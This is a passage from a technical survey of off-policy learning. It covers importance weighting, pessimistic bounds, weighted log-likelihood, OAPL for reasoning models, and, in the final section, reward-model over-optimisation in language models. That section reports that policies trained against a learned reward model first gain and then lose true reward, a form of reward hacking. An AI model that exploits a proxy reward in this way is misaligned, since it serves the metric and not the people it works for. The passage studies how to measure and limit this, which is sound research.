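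Self-normalisation does not prevent the optimiser's curse. In the three-action log, the average weight is exactly 1 for every policy that chooses only among A, B and C, so dividing by it changes nothing and A still has the highest estimate, 0.500. Self-normalisation can also hide missing data. For a policy that shows C 60% of the time and a never-logged action D otherwise, IPS gives 0.213 but the self-normalised estimate is 0.355, the same as if D earned as much as C.

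Subtracting a baseline β from the rewards has a similar effect:

β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(rᵢ − β)

For a fixed β and a fully supported policy, this estimate has no bias. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that self-normalising is equivalent, on a long log, to setting β to the value of the policy being evaluated. The baseline with the lowest variance is instead

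β* = Cov(w, wr) / Var(w)

so the best baseline has a mean squared error no higher than self-normalisation once the log is long enough. The difference may be small. For the policy that shows A and C half the time each, β* is 0.503 and the estimated value is 0.427. Self-normalising reduces the variance of IPS by 47%, and the best baseline reduces it by 48%. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a convenient default for very small logs, since β* also has to be estimated.

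Subtracting a baseline makes rewards below it negative, so capping their weights raises the estimate. Sakhi and colleagues point out that the bias then has no fixed sign, and that a proof of pessimism has to account for it separately.

### A guarantee without coverage of every action

Most early bounds for these methods required every propensity to exceed a fixed level, even for actions nobody would want to show. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini, 2023) removes this requirement for implicit exploration. The paper bounds overestimates and underestimates separately, because a sum of non-negative weighted rewards can be far too high but never below zero.

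Let Ṽ(π) be the implicit-exploration estimate and let C_γ(π) be the average of Σₐ π(a|c) r(a,c) / (π₀(a|c) + γ) over contexts. The expected estimate is V(π) − γC_γ(π). For a finite set of candidate policies Π, set b = log(2|Π|/δ)/(2γn). With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies both

Ṽ(π) ≤ V(π) + b and Ṽ(π) ≥ V(π) − b − 2γC_γ(π)

If π̂ has the highest estimate and π* is any other candidate, then

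V(π̂) ≥ Ṽ(π̂) − b ≥ Ṽ(π*) − b ≥ V(π*) − 2b − 2γC_γ(π*)

This has the same form as the proof for choosing by LCB, and again only the comparison policy needs good coverage. The limit on overestimation is the same for every policy, so it is enough to maximise the shrunken estimate without a separate penalty.

With γ = √(log(2|Π|/δ)/n), the loss is at most (2C_γ(π*) + 1) · γ. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and 100,000 records, δ is 0.05, and the comparison policy always takes an action with an expected reward of 0.35. The bound is 0.024 if the logging policy chose that action 50% of the time in every context, and 0.25 if it chose it 2% of the time.

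### Turning pessimism into a classification problem

The variance penalty requires a policy whose probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, which excludes many standard classifiers. Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023), in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism*, replace it with a *pseudo-loss*, the average over recorded contexts of Σₐ π(a|cᵢ)/π₀(a|cᵢ). The objective is the IPS estimate minus β times the pseudo-loss, where β here sets the strength of the penalty. Because both parts are linear in π, training takes three steps:

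1. For each record, give every action a a score of −β/π₀(a|cᵢ).
2. Add rᵢ/π₀(aᵢ|cᵢ) to the score of the logged action.
3. Train a cost-sensitive classifier, which learns from a separate score for each possible answer, to choose actions with a high total score.

In the three-action log with β = 0.01, the totals per impression are −0.010 for A, 0.283 for B and 0.344 for C. The method needs the propensity of every action in every recorded context, and each propensity must be above zero.

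Wang and colleagues turned four large classification datasets into bandit logs and varied the log length, number of actions, type of loss and logging policy. The pseudo-loss improved on training without pessimism by a median of 11.7% across these conditions and did worse in only 0.5% of them. The variance penalty improved on it by a median of 19.1% where it could be used, but training took about ten times as long. On one dataset of letters, policy-gradient training had an average loss of 0.455 with IPS, 0.324 with the variance penalty and 0.316 with the pseudo-loss.

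They conclude that one should always use pessimism when learning from a log. The gains are consistent, but the unpenalised IPS baseline was weak because they code outcomes as losses between 0 and 1. Zero is then the best value, and unpenalised IPS favours actions absent from the log. Part of the improvement may come from correcting this, which rescaling the rewards would also do.

Gabbianelli and colleagues trained on logs from 20 policies of varying randomness, using 20 settings of each method. Implicit exploration and a propensity floor performed almost identically and worked well over most of the range, but the pseudo-loss was much more sensitive to its setting, β. Some of their logging policies had propensities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so even a tiny β created a huge penalty. Wang and colleagues mixed at least 1% uniform exploration into every logging policy, which limited the size of the pseudo-loss.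 The pseudo-loss therefore suits a service that deliberately explores, but implicit exploration is safer if some propensities may be close to zero.

### A bound that still holds after training

A *PAC-Bayes* bound holds for all policies in a family at once, so it remains valid for a policy that training selected for its high estimated reward.

The construction treats a policy as a random mixture of decision rules, each of which assigns one action to every context. To act, the system draws a rule from a distribution Q and follows it. Before looking at the rewards, one also fixes a *prior* distribution P, usually one that reproduces the logging policy. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, prove such a bound for a linear form of logarithmic smoothing:

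V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ π(aᵢ|cᵢ) · log(1 + λrᵢ/π₀(aᵢ|cᵢ)) / λ

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a fixed λ, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

V(π_Q) ≥ V̂(π_Q) − [ KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) ] / (λn)

where π_Q is the policy that Q produces. The KL term charges for moving away from the prior, and the charge falls as the log grows. Training maximises the right-hand side, and the final value is a guaranteed minimum for the deployed policy's average reward. If it exceeds the logging policy's value, the new policy is an improvement with the stated probability. Otherwise, Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin advise keeping the old policy and collecting more data. The guarantee depends on correct propensities, independent records and users who behave as they did in the log.

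In the three-action log, Q is a set of probabilities for A, B and C. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the highest guaranteed click rate for any policy is 0.038, so 102 records are too few to guarantee an improvement over the logged rate of 0.363. If the log were 1,000 times as long with the same proportions, and λ were 1/√n, the guaranteed click rate for always showing A would be 0.442. A would then have 1,000 clicks in 2,000 impressions, and choosing it would be reasonable.

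*Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* uses a looser version of this idea to derive a simple training rule, which penalises the squared distance between the new policy's parameters and those of the logging policy. This penalty is easy to add to any gradient method, but once its weight λ is tuned by hand, the objective no longer guarantees an improvement.

### Comparing the weight corrections

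Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues trained policies by maximising five PAC-Bayes bounds in 200 scenarios made from four classification datasets. The table shows the average improvement over the logging policy as a share of the largest possible improvement. The first column uses the value the bound guarantees, and the second uses the policy's true value.

| Weight correction | Guaranteed improvement | Actual improvement |
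|---|---|---|
| Propensity floor | 14.48% | 28.13% |
| Propensity floor with baseline | 21.28% | 33.64% |
| Exponential smoothing | 7.78% | 29.44% |
| Implicit exploration | 24.74% | 36.70% |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 26.31% | 36.76% |

Logarithmic smoothing gave the strongest guarantee, but its policies performed no better than those from implicit exploration. Exponential smoothing had by far the weakest guarantee but still produced slightly better policies than the floor without a baseline. A tighter bound mainly helps a team that needs to certify a policy before deployment or choose among several finished ones.

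The logarithmic-smoothing bound is tighter than the older variance-based bound by a larger margin. On a dataset of chess positions with 4,096 records, it was within 12% of the true value of a fixed policy, while the variance-based bound was off by 33%. With 16,384 records, the variance-based bound was still off by 14%.

These comparisons change the weight correction and the bound together, so it is unclear which of them improved the results. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) separate the two in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning with Regularized Importance Sampling* by deriving one bound that applies to any correction. The bound penalises distance from the prior, the bias that the correction introduces, and the average squared weight. They trained softmax policies on two ten-class image datasets, using logging policies that ranged from worse than random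 to fairly good.

With the same bound, propensity floors, implicit exploration and exponential smoothing performed about equally well. A fourth correction, which replaces w with w/((1−λ)w + λ), did worse on average, although every correction had at least one setting that reached the best performance. An earlier paper had attributed large gains to exponential smoothing, but Aouali and colleagues suggest that these may have come from that paper's training objective. A simpler objective with three hand-set penalties did better than maximising the bound, possibly because optimising the bound required noisy sampling. The experiments used only ten actions, far fewer than a typical catalogue contains, and large catalogues make all of these objectives harder to optimise. Still, the study gives little reason to replace a working propensity floor with a newer formula.

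Heavy-tailed rewards, such as purchase amounts, are a possible exception. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, propose the estimate

(1/λ) · log( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(λrᵢwᵢ) ), with λ below zero

When a weighted reward is very large, its exponential is almost zero, so increasing that reward further hardly changes the estimate. With λ = −0.1, the three actions score 0.098, 0.228 and 0.342, so C has the highest score. Unlike the corrections in the earlier table, this formula combines all the records before taking the logarithm, so each record's influence depends on the others.

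Behnamnia and colleagues illustrate the estimator on a Pareto distribution with infinite variance and a true mean of 1. With 10,000 samples, its mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.838 for the ordinary average. But its bias was 0.163, compared with 0.004, and did not shrink as the sample grew because λ stayed fixed. They also prove a bound on the loss from training with the estimator, without assuming that the weighted rewards have finite variance. They report that it produces better policies than competing methods when rewards or propensities are noisy. The case for the estimator is weaker for clicks, which are never larger than 1.

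### Importance weights over a whole session

The methods so far treat each decision separately. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) applies capped weights to sequences of music recommendations, using Yambda-5B, a public log of five billion listening events. The reward for a track is 1 if the user liked it, plus a tenth of the fraction they listened to. Each action gets credit for the discounted rewards in the rest of the session.

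The log has no propensities, so they first train a network to predict which track the old system showed. They then train the new policy with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, starting from a copy of that network. Each step's weight is the product of the probability ratios for that step and up to nine later ones, capped at 0.5. Multiplying ratios makes the problem of large weights much worse, because ten ratios of 1.2 multiply to 6.2. It can also make weights very small, since ten ratios of 0.8 multiply to 0.11.

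The method divides the gradient by the sum of the discounted capped weights, so only their relative sizes matter, and a cap of 0.5 is less extreme than it sounds. At the start every ratio is 1, so every weight is at the cap. A record loses influence only when the new policy has become less than half as likely as the old one to follow that stretch of the session. The method is therefore close to imitating logged actions in proportion to the rewards that followed, while ignoring parts of the log that the policy has moved away from.

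They compared policies with a doubly robust estimate built on a model of user feedback:

| Training method | Estimated session reward |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, ten ratios, cap 0.5 | 0.6306 |
| REINFORCE, one ratio, cap 0.5 | 0.6250 |
| Imitating only liked or fully played tracks | 0.6184 |
| REINFORCE without importance weights | 0.6130 |
| Imitating all recommended tracks | 0.6046 |

Without importance weights, REINFORCE did worse than imitating the successful recommendations, so its advantage over that baseline came entirely from the weights. Using 15 ratios instead of ten slightly lowered the doubly robust estimate. Raising the cap to 10 left the estimate at 0.6306, but the share of tracks users went on to hear that were among the policy's top 100 candidates fell from 30.9% to 28.1%.

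The best policy beats imitating successes by only 2%, and Matveev and colleagues give no standard errors. All the evaluations are offline and rely on estimated propensities. A purely importance-weighted estimate of the same policy's session reward was 1.47, about two and a half times the logged average of 0.59, which suggests that the weights are unreliable over whole sessions. Confirming the gain would require an online test.

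## Policy training without importance weights

An objective can estimate a policy's value accurately and still be hard to maximise. The previous section compared IPS objectives mainly by which policy maximises them, but gradient training also has to reach that policy. Aouali and Sakhi (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, argue that with large catalogues, the difficulty of optimisation is a bigger obstacle than inaccurate value estimates.

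### Plateaus and local maxima

Suppose there is one context and K actions, and only one action earns a reward, which is always 1. The value of a policy is then p, the probability that it takes this action. If a softmax policy has a separate score for each action, the slope of p with respect to the good action's score is p(1−p), which is almost zero when p is small. Training that starts from a uniform policy, with p = 1/K, therefore begins on a plateau when K is large.

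Aouali and Sakhi prove a limit on how fast training can raise p, the probability that the policy takes the good action. A gradient step of size 1 or less raises p by at most 4.5p², so it lowers 1/p by at most 4.5. With K actions, 1/p starts at K and must fall to 10 before the policy takes the good action 10% of the time. This takes at least (K−10)/4.5 steps, which is 220 for a thousand actions and about 222,000 for a million. The limit applies to plain IPS, IPS with a propensity floor, the doubly robust estimate and any other estimate that is linear in the policy's probabilities.

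Importance weights explain the plateau. The gradient multiplies each record's reward by its weight, so a rewarded action hardly counts if the new policy takes it much less often than the logging policy did. Capping the weights does not help, because these weights are already too small.

Training can also stop at a poor policy. Suppose that three items have feature values of −1, 0 and 1 and click rates of 0.4, 0 and 0.5, and that a softmax policy scores each item by its feature value times a single parameter θ. If θ starts below −0.33, training lowers it and the policy ends up showing the item with a click rate of 0.4, whereas a higher start leads to the item with a click rate of 0.5. Aouali and Sakhi use an earlier theorem to show that the number of such local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions. These maxima arise only when actions share parameters, as they do in most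 large recommenders. With one context and a separate score for each action, there are plateaus but no such maxima.

One remedy is to restrict the policy to actions that the logging policy might have shown in that context. With non-negative rewards, this doesn't lower the highest IPS estimate a policy can reach, because IPS assigns every other action a value of zero. If the logging policy chose among 100 items for each user, the relevant number of actions falls from a million to 100. But the objective has the same form, so it can still have plateaus and local maxima.

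### Weighted log-likelihood

The alternative is to train the policy to imitate the logged actions, with more weight on those that were rewarded. This *weighted log-likelihood* objective is

(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ · log π(aᵢ|cᵢ)

where gᵢ is a non-negative weight computed from the reward and sometimes the propensity. The weights stay fixed during training, whereas importance weights change with the policy.

For a *linear softmax* policy, whose scores f(a,c) are linear in its parameters, the objective is concave, so every local maximum is a global one. The proof is short. The logarithm of a softmax probability is

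log π(a|c) = f(a,c) − log Σ_b exp f(b,c)

The first term is linear in the parameters and the second, which is subtracted from it, is convex, so the difference is concave. A sum of concave functions with non-negative weights is also concave. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the parameters makes the maximum unique.

In the example with one rewarded action, this changes the objective from p to log p, whose slope is 1−p. Starting from a uniform policy over a million actions, 12 gradient steps of size 1 now bring p above 10%. In the three-item example with a uniform logging policy, training reaches θ = 0.17 from any starting point. That policy earns only 0.31 because it still shows all three items often. However, its most probable item is the best one, so a service that always shows the most probable item earns 0.50.

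Weighting each record by its reward also makes the objective pessimistic. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, build on an earlier bound for recommenders that uses the inequality w ≥ 1 + log w. If rewards are non-negative and w is the importance weight, then

V(π) = E[r·w] ≥ E[r·(1 + log w)]

where the averages are over the logging policy's choices. The right-hand side is the reward-weighted log-likelihood plus a constant, and it equals the true value when π = π₀. With unlimited data, any policy that scores higher on it than the logging policy is therefore a real improvement.

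When a rewarded record has a weight of 51, the bound credits it with 4.9 instead of 51. As a weight approaches zero, the bound falls without limit, so the policy cannot give zero probability to an action that earned a reward. The objective is therefore a very poor estimate of value. In the three-action log, any policy that always shows the same action scores minus infinity.

### What each version aims at

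In a single context, the expected objective is Σₐ π₀(a) · ḡ(a) · log π(a), where ḡ(a) is the average weight on records of action a. Maximising it subject to the probabilities summing to one requires π₀(a)ḡ(a)/π(a) to be the same for every action, so the target policy is proportional to π₀(a) · ḡ(a). For the three-action log, with true click rates again of 0.30 for A and 0.35 for B and C, the targets are:

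| Weight on each record | Target proportional to | A | B | C | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | π₀ | 0.020 | 0.069 | 0.912 | 0.349 |
| r | r · π₀ | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.892 | 0.349 |
| exp(r/β), β = 1 | average of exp(r/β) · π₀ | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.904 | 0.349 |
| r / max(π₀, τ), τ = 0.1 | r · π₀ / max(π₀, τ) | 0.131 | 0.394 | 0.475 | 0.343 |
| r / max(π₀, τ), τ = 0.01 | r, as every propensity exceeds τ | 0.390 | 0.334 | 0.276 | 0.331 |

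With weight r, the target shows each action in proportion to its number of clicks (1, 3 and 33). A lucky click on a rare item therefore counts no more than any other click, and the method needs no propensities. Conservative regression with μ = π reaches the same policy when α equals the average logged reward, which is 0.363 here.

This caution gives up some clicks. If the click rates are exact, the target's value is the logging policy's value plus the variance of the click rates divided by their average. If the log shows two items equally often, with click rates of 0.30 and 0.40, the target gets 0.357, whereas always showing the better item gets 0.40. Always showing the target's most probable item is not a safe alternative, because that is the item with the most clicks, and it may have the most clicks only because the old system showed it most often.

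The clipped version corrects for how often the system showed each action, down to the floor τ. Its most probable action is the one that IPS with the same floor would choose. Aouali and Sakhi therefore suggest training with the clipped likelihood and deploying the most probable action, which targets the same decision as IPS through an easier objective. But the floor matters as much as it does for IPS. In the table, the most probable action is C with τ = 0.1 but A with τ = 0.01.

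Exponential weights depend on the temperature β. Aouali and Sakhi describe a low β as greedy reward maximisation. This is correct when an action's reward in a given context never varies. With noisy clicks coded as 0 and 1, a low β only makes the weight on unclicked records negligible, so the target becomes the same as when records are weighted by r.

How rewards are coded also matters. Counting a click as 2 and no click as 1 moves the reward-weighted target back towards plain imitation, with probabilities of 0.022, 0.072 and 0.906. Negative rewards are worse, because neither the concavity proof nor the lower bound then holds.

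### Catalogues of up to a million items

Aouali and Sakhi tested these objectives on logs simulated from three public datasets: MovieLens with 60,000 items, Twitch with 200,000 and GoodReads with one million. They used half of each user's history as the context and hid the other half. The logging policy chose among the 100 items that best matched the visible half, and the reward was 1 if the chosen item was in the hidden half. The GoodReads log had 400,000 records, an average of 0.4 per item.

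They trained each method with a range of batch sizes and three learning-rate schedules. Small changes to these settings could make the performance of the IPS-based methods collapse. Weighted likelihood did well across the settings and gave the best policies on all three datasets. Over five random seeds, the standard deviation of its results was roughly a tenth of that of the IPS methods. The plateau theorem covers plain gradient ascent, but the seed comparison used Adam, which rescales small gradients, so the IPS methods were hard to train even with a standard optimiser.

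How accurately an objective estimated a policy's value did not predict the quality of the policies it trained. Exponential smoothing had a larger estimation error than marginalised IPS, which computes importance weights for clusters of items, but exponential smoothing trained better policies. The errors of the weighted-likelihood objectives were too large to fit on the same plot.

The clearest evidence comes from comparing OffCEM and POTEC, two methods with the same optimal policy. OffCEM combines cluster-level importance weights with a reward model and trains a policy over all items. POTEC uses the reward model to choose the item within each cluster and trains a policy only over the clusters (2,000 in these experiments). POTEC did consistently better, which Aouali and Sakhi attribute to easier optimisation. Restricting IPS to the 100 items the logging policy might have shown also made it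 much more stable, and the same restriction improved clipped weighted likelihood.

The advantage of clipped likelihood was smaller with smaller catalogues. In versions of MovieLens with up to 500 items, IPS with a propensity floor improved faster at first, but clipped likelihood had found a better policy after ten passes over the data. With larger catalogues, clipped likelihood improved faster and found a better policy.

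In another experiment, Aouali and Sakhi tested whether IPS objectives with pessimistic penalties could beat clipped weighted likelihood. They tried the variance penalty and PAC-Bayes versions of clipping, exponential smoothing and logarithmic smoothing, each with several penalty strengths, and none did at any strength. A strong enough penalty on the squared distance from the logging policy's parameters does make the objective concave, but it also keeps the policy very close to the logging policy.

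This result does not show that pessimism is useless, because clipped likelihood is itself cautious about rare actions, so the experiment compares two kinds of caution. The standard simulation also has no reward noise, so there are no lucky clicks for pessimism to guard against. In a separate test with reward noise, weighted likelihood still outperformed the IPS methods, and exponential weights did better than the clipped version as the noise and the average reward rose.

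Aouali and Sakhi state three limits:

- Weighted likelihood cannot estimate a policy's value or choose among finished policies.
- The concavity proof applies only to linear softmax policies. It covers a recommender that trains a final linear layer on top of a fixed network, but not one that trains the whole network.
- The targets depend on the logging policy, so they may be poor if it rarely showed the best actions. IPS methods share this problem to some extent, because they too depend on which actions the logging policy took.

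Reward regression avoids the difficulty in another way because it needs no policy training. It predicts the reward of each action, and the action with the highest prediction is chosen. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* proposes a reward regression in which the parameters of different actions depend on shared hidden factors. Its advantage over ordinary reward regression grew with the number of actions.

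### Reward-weighted fine-tuning for conversation

Weighted likelihood is easy to apply to language models because it is ordinary fine-tuning with a weight on each example. It also suits conversations of several turns, because the logarithm turns a product of probability ratios into a sum. ReFit, a method from Mukherjee and colleagues, weights the log-probability of each of the agent's turns by the reward for the whole conversation.

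A variant called SWiFt standardises each reward by subtracting the average reward of several conversations about the same task and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. This makes some weights negative, so the objective is no longer a lower bound on the policy's value.

To test SWiFt, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conversations about questions from six question-answering datasets. They used each dataset both with and without an instruction for the model to write out its reasoning. A scripted user asked a question, encouraged the model to think further and then requested a final answer. GPT-4o rated each conversation, and its overall rating served as the reward. SWiFt had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 12 comparisons and was among the top two in 10.

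On ARC science questions, with written reasoning, accuracy was 79.9% for SWiFt, 78.9% for ReFit, 69.9% for fine-tuning only on the best conversations and 37.7% for the untrained model. Using the full range of rewards therefore worked better than keeping only the best conversations.

The methods' results are less impressive on the reward they were trained on. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, SWiFt raised accuracy from 27.7% to 70.3%, but GPT-4o's overall rating fell from 5.87 to 5.59. GPT-4o also rated the untrained model's answers as slightly more accurate. Much of the measured gain in accuracy may therefore come from answering in the expected format. Because the user was scripted and the ratings were automatic, it is also unclear how well the method would work on a log of real conversations.

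### Regression on the log-ratio for reasoning models

Developers often train reasoning models by having them write several solutions to a problem and rewarding the correct ones. Writing solutions is slow, so the copy of the model that writes them is often older than the copy being trained. The older copy is in effect a logging policy. The usual algorithms, PPO and its variant GRPO, handle the difference between the two copies with clipped probability ratios.

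Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, replace the ratios with a regression called OAPL. It starts from the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from π₀, the older copy. That policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), so its probabilities satisfy

β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) = r(x,y) − V(x)

for every response y to a prompt x, where V(x) = β log E[exp(r/β)] and the average is over the older copy's responses. The right-hand side is the *advantage*, the reward minus a baseline. Training proceeds as follows:

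1. The older copy writes a group of G responses to each prompt, and a checker scores them.
2. The baseline V̂ is β times the logarithm of the group's average of exp(r/β).
3. Gradient steps reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation for the sampled responses.
4. After L steps, the new model replaces the older copy, and the stored responses are deleted.

The probability ratio appears only inside a logarithm, as the quantity being fitted, and never multiplies a reward.

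In a comparison on competition mathematics, OAPL replaced the older copy every 50 steps, while GRPO used responses at most one step old. OAPL had higher accuracy on all three sets of benchmarks, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts at each problem. It also remained stable when it replaced the copy every 100 steps.

For programming, Ritter and colleagues trained a model with OAPL on just two rounds of stored responses, with a lag of about 400 steps. It matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which started from the same base model and trained with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 responses, while DeepCoder used about 650,000, some of them shorter. However, Ritter and colleagues chose the OAPL checkpoint with the best test score out of four, which somewhat favours OAPL.

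### How the baseline sets the degree of caution

In practice, Ritter and colleagues used different values of β in OAPL, 1 or 5 to compute the baseline and 0.01 or 0.001 in the regression. The target may therefore not be the exponential KL policy that the equation suggests. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) explain why this matters in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*.

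Let A be the advantage. Expanding the squared difference shows that the regression is equivalent to maximising

A · log π − (β/2) · ( log(π/π₀) )²

averaged over the older copy's responses. This is weighted log-likelihood with a penalty for moving away from π₀, although A can be negative. Let ρ = π/π₀ be the factor by which the target policy multiplies a response's probability. Maximising the objective subject to the probabilities summing to one gives

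log ρ + κρ = A/β

where κ is the same for all responses to a prompt and makes the probabilities sum to one. If κ = 0, the target is the exponential one, ρ = exp(A/β). A positive κ makes the target more cautious, and a negative κ makes it more aggressive. At A/β = 5, the exponential target multiplies the probability by 148, but with κ = 1 the factor is only about 3.7, because 3.7 + log 3.7 is about 5. For large advantages, the cautious factor grows roughly in proportion to A/β, much like that of a policy with a chi-squared penalty.

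This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the exponential target leaves a probability unchanged at A = 0, while the target with κ = 1 does so at A = β. At the same distance above those points, the factors are 55 for the exponential target and 3.7 for the target with κ = 1. When responses are simply right or wrong, the new policy also cannot make correct responses more than 1/p times as likely, where p is the probability that the older copy is right. A factor of 148 is therefore possible only on problems that the older copy solves less than 0.7% of the time.

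In ordinary policy-gradient training, subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the target. Here the baseline determines κ, which is positive when the average of exp(A/β) over the older copy's responses exceeds 1. Consider a prompt with four possible responses, all equally likely under the older copy, of which one is correct and earns 1. With β = 0.1 in the regression, four baselines give these targets:

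| Baseline | Value | Factor for the correct response | Factor for each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAPL formula, temperature 0.1 | 0.861 | 4.00 | 0.0002 |
| OAPL formula, temperature 1 | 0.357 | 3.92 | 0.03 |
| Average reward | 0.250 | 3.78 | 0.07 |
| Average reward minus β | 0.150 | 3.52 | 0.16 |

A lower baseline leaves more probability on the other responses. Raising the temperature of OAPL's baseline lowers it to close to the average reward, which explains why using two temperatures makes the method more cautious.

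With a single temperature, the target is exponential within each sampled group, as in the first row. But most prompts have far more possible responses than a group contains, so the baseline varies from group to group. Sakhi and colleagues prove that this variation makes κ negative on average, which makes the target more aggressive than the exponential one. They recommend the baseline in the last row, which guarantees that κ is at least 1 and needs no second temperature.

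Sakhi and colleagues tested this baseline on Qwen3-8B with groups of four responses to mathematics problems. With a lag of 32 steps, it stayed stable at β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL became unstable at small β, losing accuracy and quickly producing less varied responses. With lags of 32, 128 and 256 steps, the new baseline was again more stable than OAPL and reached higher accuracy. However, the OAPL runs used a single temperature. The experiments therefore show that the original formula is fragile, but they don't compare the new baseline with the two-temperature version that Ritter and colleagues used. Sakhi and colleagues also report their results only as curves.

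These methods need changes before they can use an ordinary log of user feedback, which usually contains one response per prompt. With a group of one, OAPL's baseline equals the reward, so every advantage is zero and training provides no signal for changing the policy. The shifted baseline gives every record the same advantage, β, whether or not the user liked the response. A service would have to collect feedback on several responses to the same prompt or estimate the baseline with a reward model. Reward-weighted likelihood works with a single response, provided the rewards are non-negative.

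## Language models: limiting over-optimisation of a reward learned from recorded preferences

When a language model answers a prompt, the action is a whole text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 pieces, so a log contains almost none of the responses a new policy might give. Importance weights multiply across the pieces of a response, as they do across the steps of a session, so making each of 100 pieces 10% more likely gives the response a weight of about 13,800. Training therefore relies on a reward model that generalises from recorded responses to new ones, and over-optimisation happens where the model generalises badly.

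The feedback often differs too. Each record may hold a prompt x and two responses rather than a click, where y⁺ is the response somebody preferred and y⁻ is the other.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The *Bradley–Terry model* turns rewards into choice probabilities:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means minimising

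−Σ log σ( r̂(x,y⁺) − r̂(x,y⁻) )

over the recorded comparisons. If a response appears once and wins, this loss keeps falling as its predicted reward rises. A model that could score every response separately would give it an infinite reward, which is the optimiser's curse in an extreme form. Real reward models share parameters across responses, so the error is finite but spreads to similar texts.

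The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change its result. Comparisons can therefore show which response is better, but not whether either is good.

The usual next step is to train the policy to maximise

average of r̂(x,y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy. The solution is exponential, like OAPL's target, with Z(x) making the probabilities sum to one:

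π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r̂(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) combines the two steps. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sets out the derivation. Solving this equation for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x), which can be substituted into the Bradley–Terry loss. Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both responses, so the loss depends only on the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to inspect, but the policy still implies a reward, with the same kinds of error.

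### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a small model and tracked the reward the gold model gave the policy's responses.

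Gold reward first rose and then fell. With d = √KL(π‖π_ref), these curves fitted well:

Best-of-N sampling: d(α − βd)
Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using N up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

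Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold reward, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no improvement over chance. The gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for a larger policy as for a smaller one. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

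DPO and similar methods follow the same pattern even though they train no reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to win rates judged by GPT-4, and the curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting the objective for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

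Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons, M. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of responses are independent, normally distributed draws with standard deviation s. Two limits apply:

- A policy at KL divergence K from the reference can gain at most s√(2K).
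- M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. If a fraction p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), roughly the amount by which the best of 2pM normal draws exceeds the average.

The achievable gain therefore grows like the square root of the smaller of K and log M. While log M is the smaller, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles it, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The allowance for KL divergence should also grow only with log M, but the rule cannot be used to set its starting level because p is unknown.

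To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward under best-of-N, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The test therefore hardly distinguishes between the two logarithmic forms, though √log M fitted better for the larger reward models. The fits were somewhat looser when noise changed about a third of the labels.

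These experiments chose among responses written by the reference model, or reweighted them, and the search stopped at a KL divergence of about 8. Reinforcement learning can go much further, as in the PET experiments described earlier, where the run with an ordinary reward model and no penalty reached a KL divergence of 193. The rule also remains untested on human preferences.

### A small error that the KL penalty does not contain

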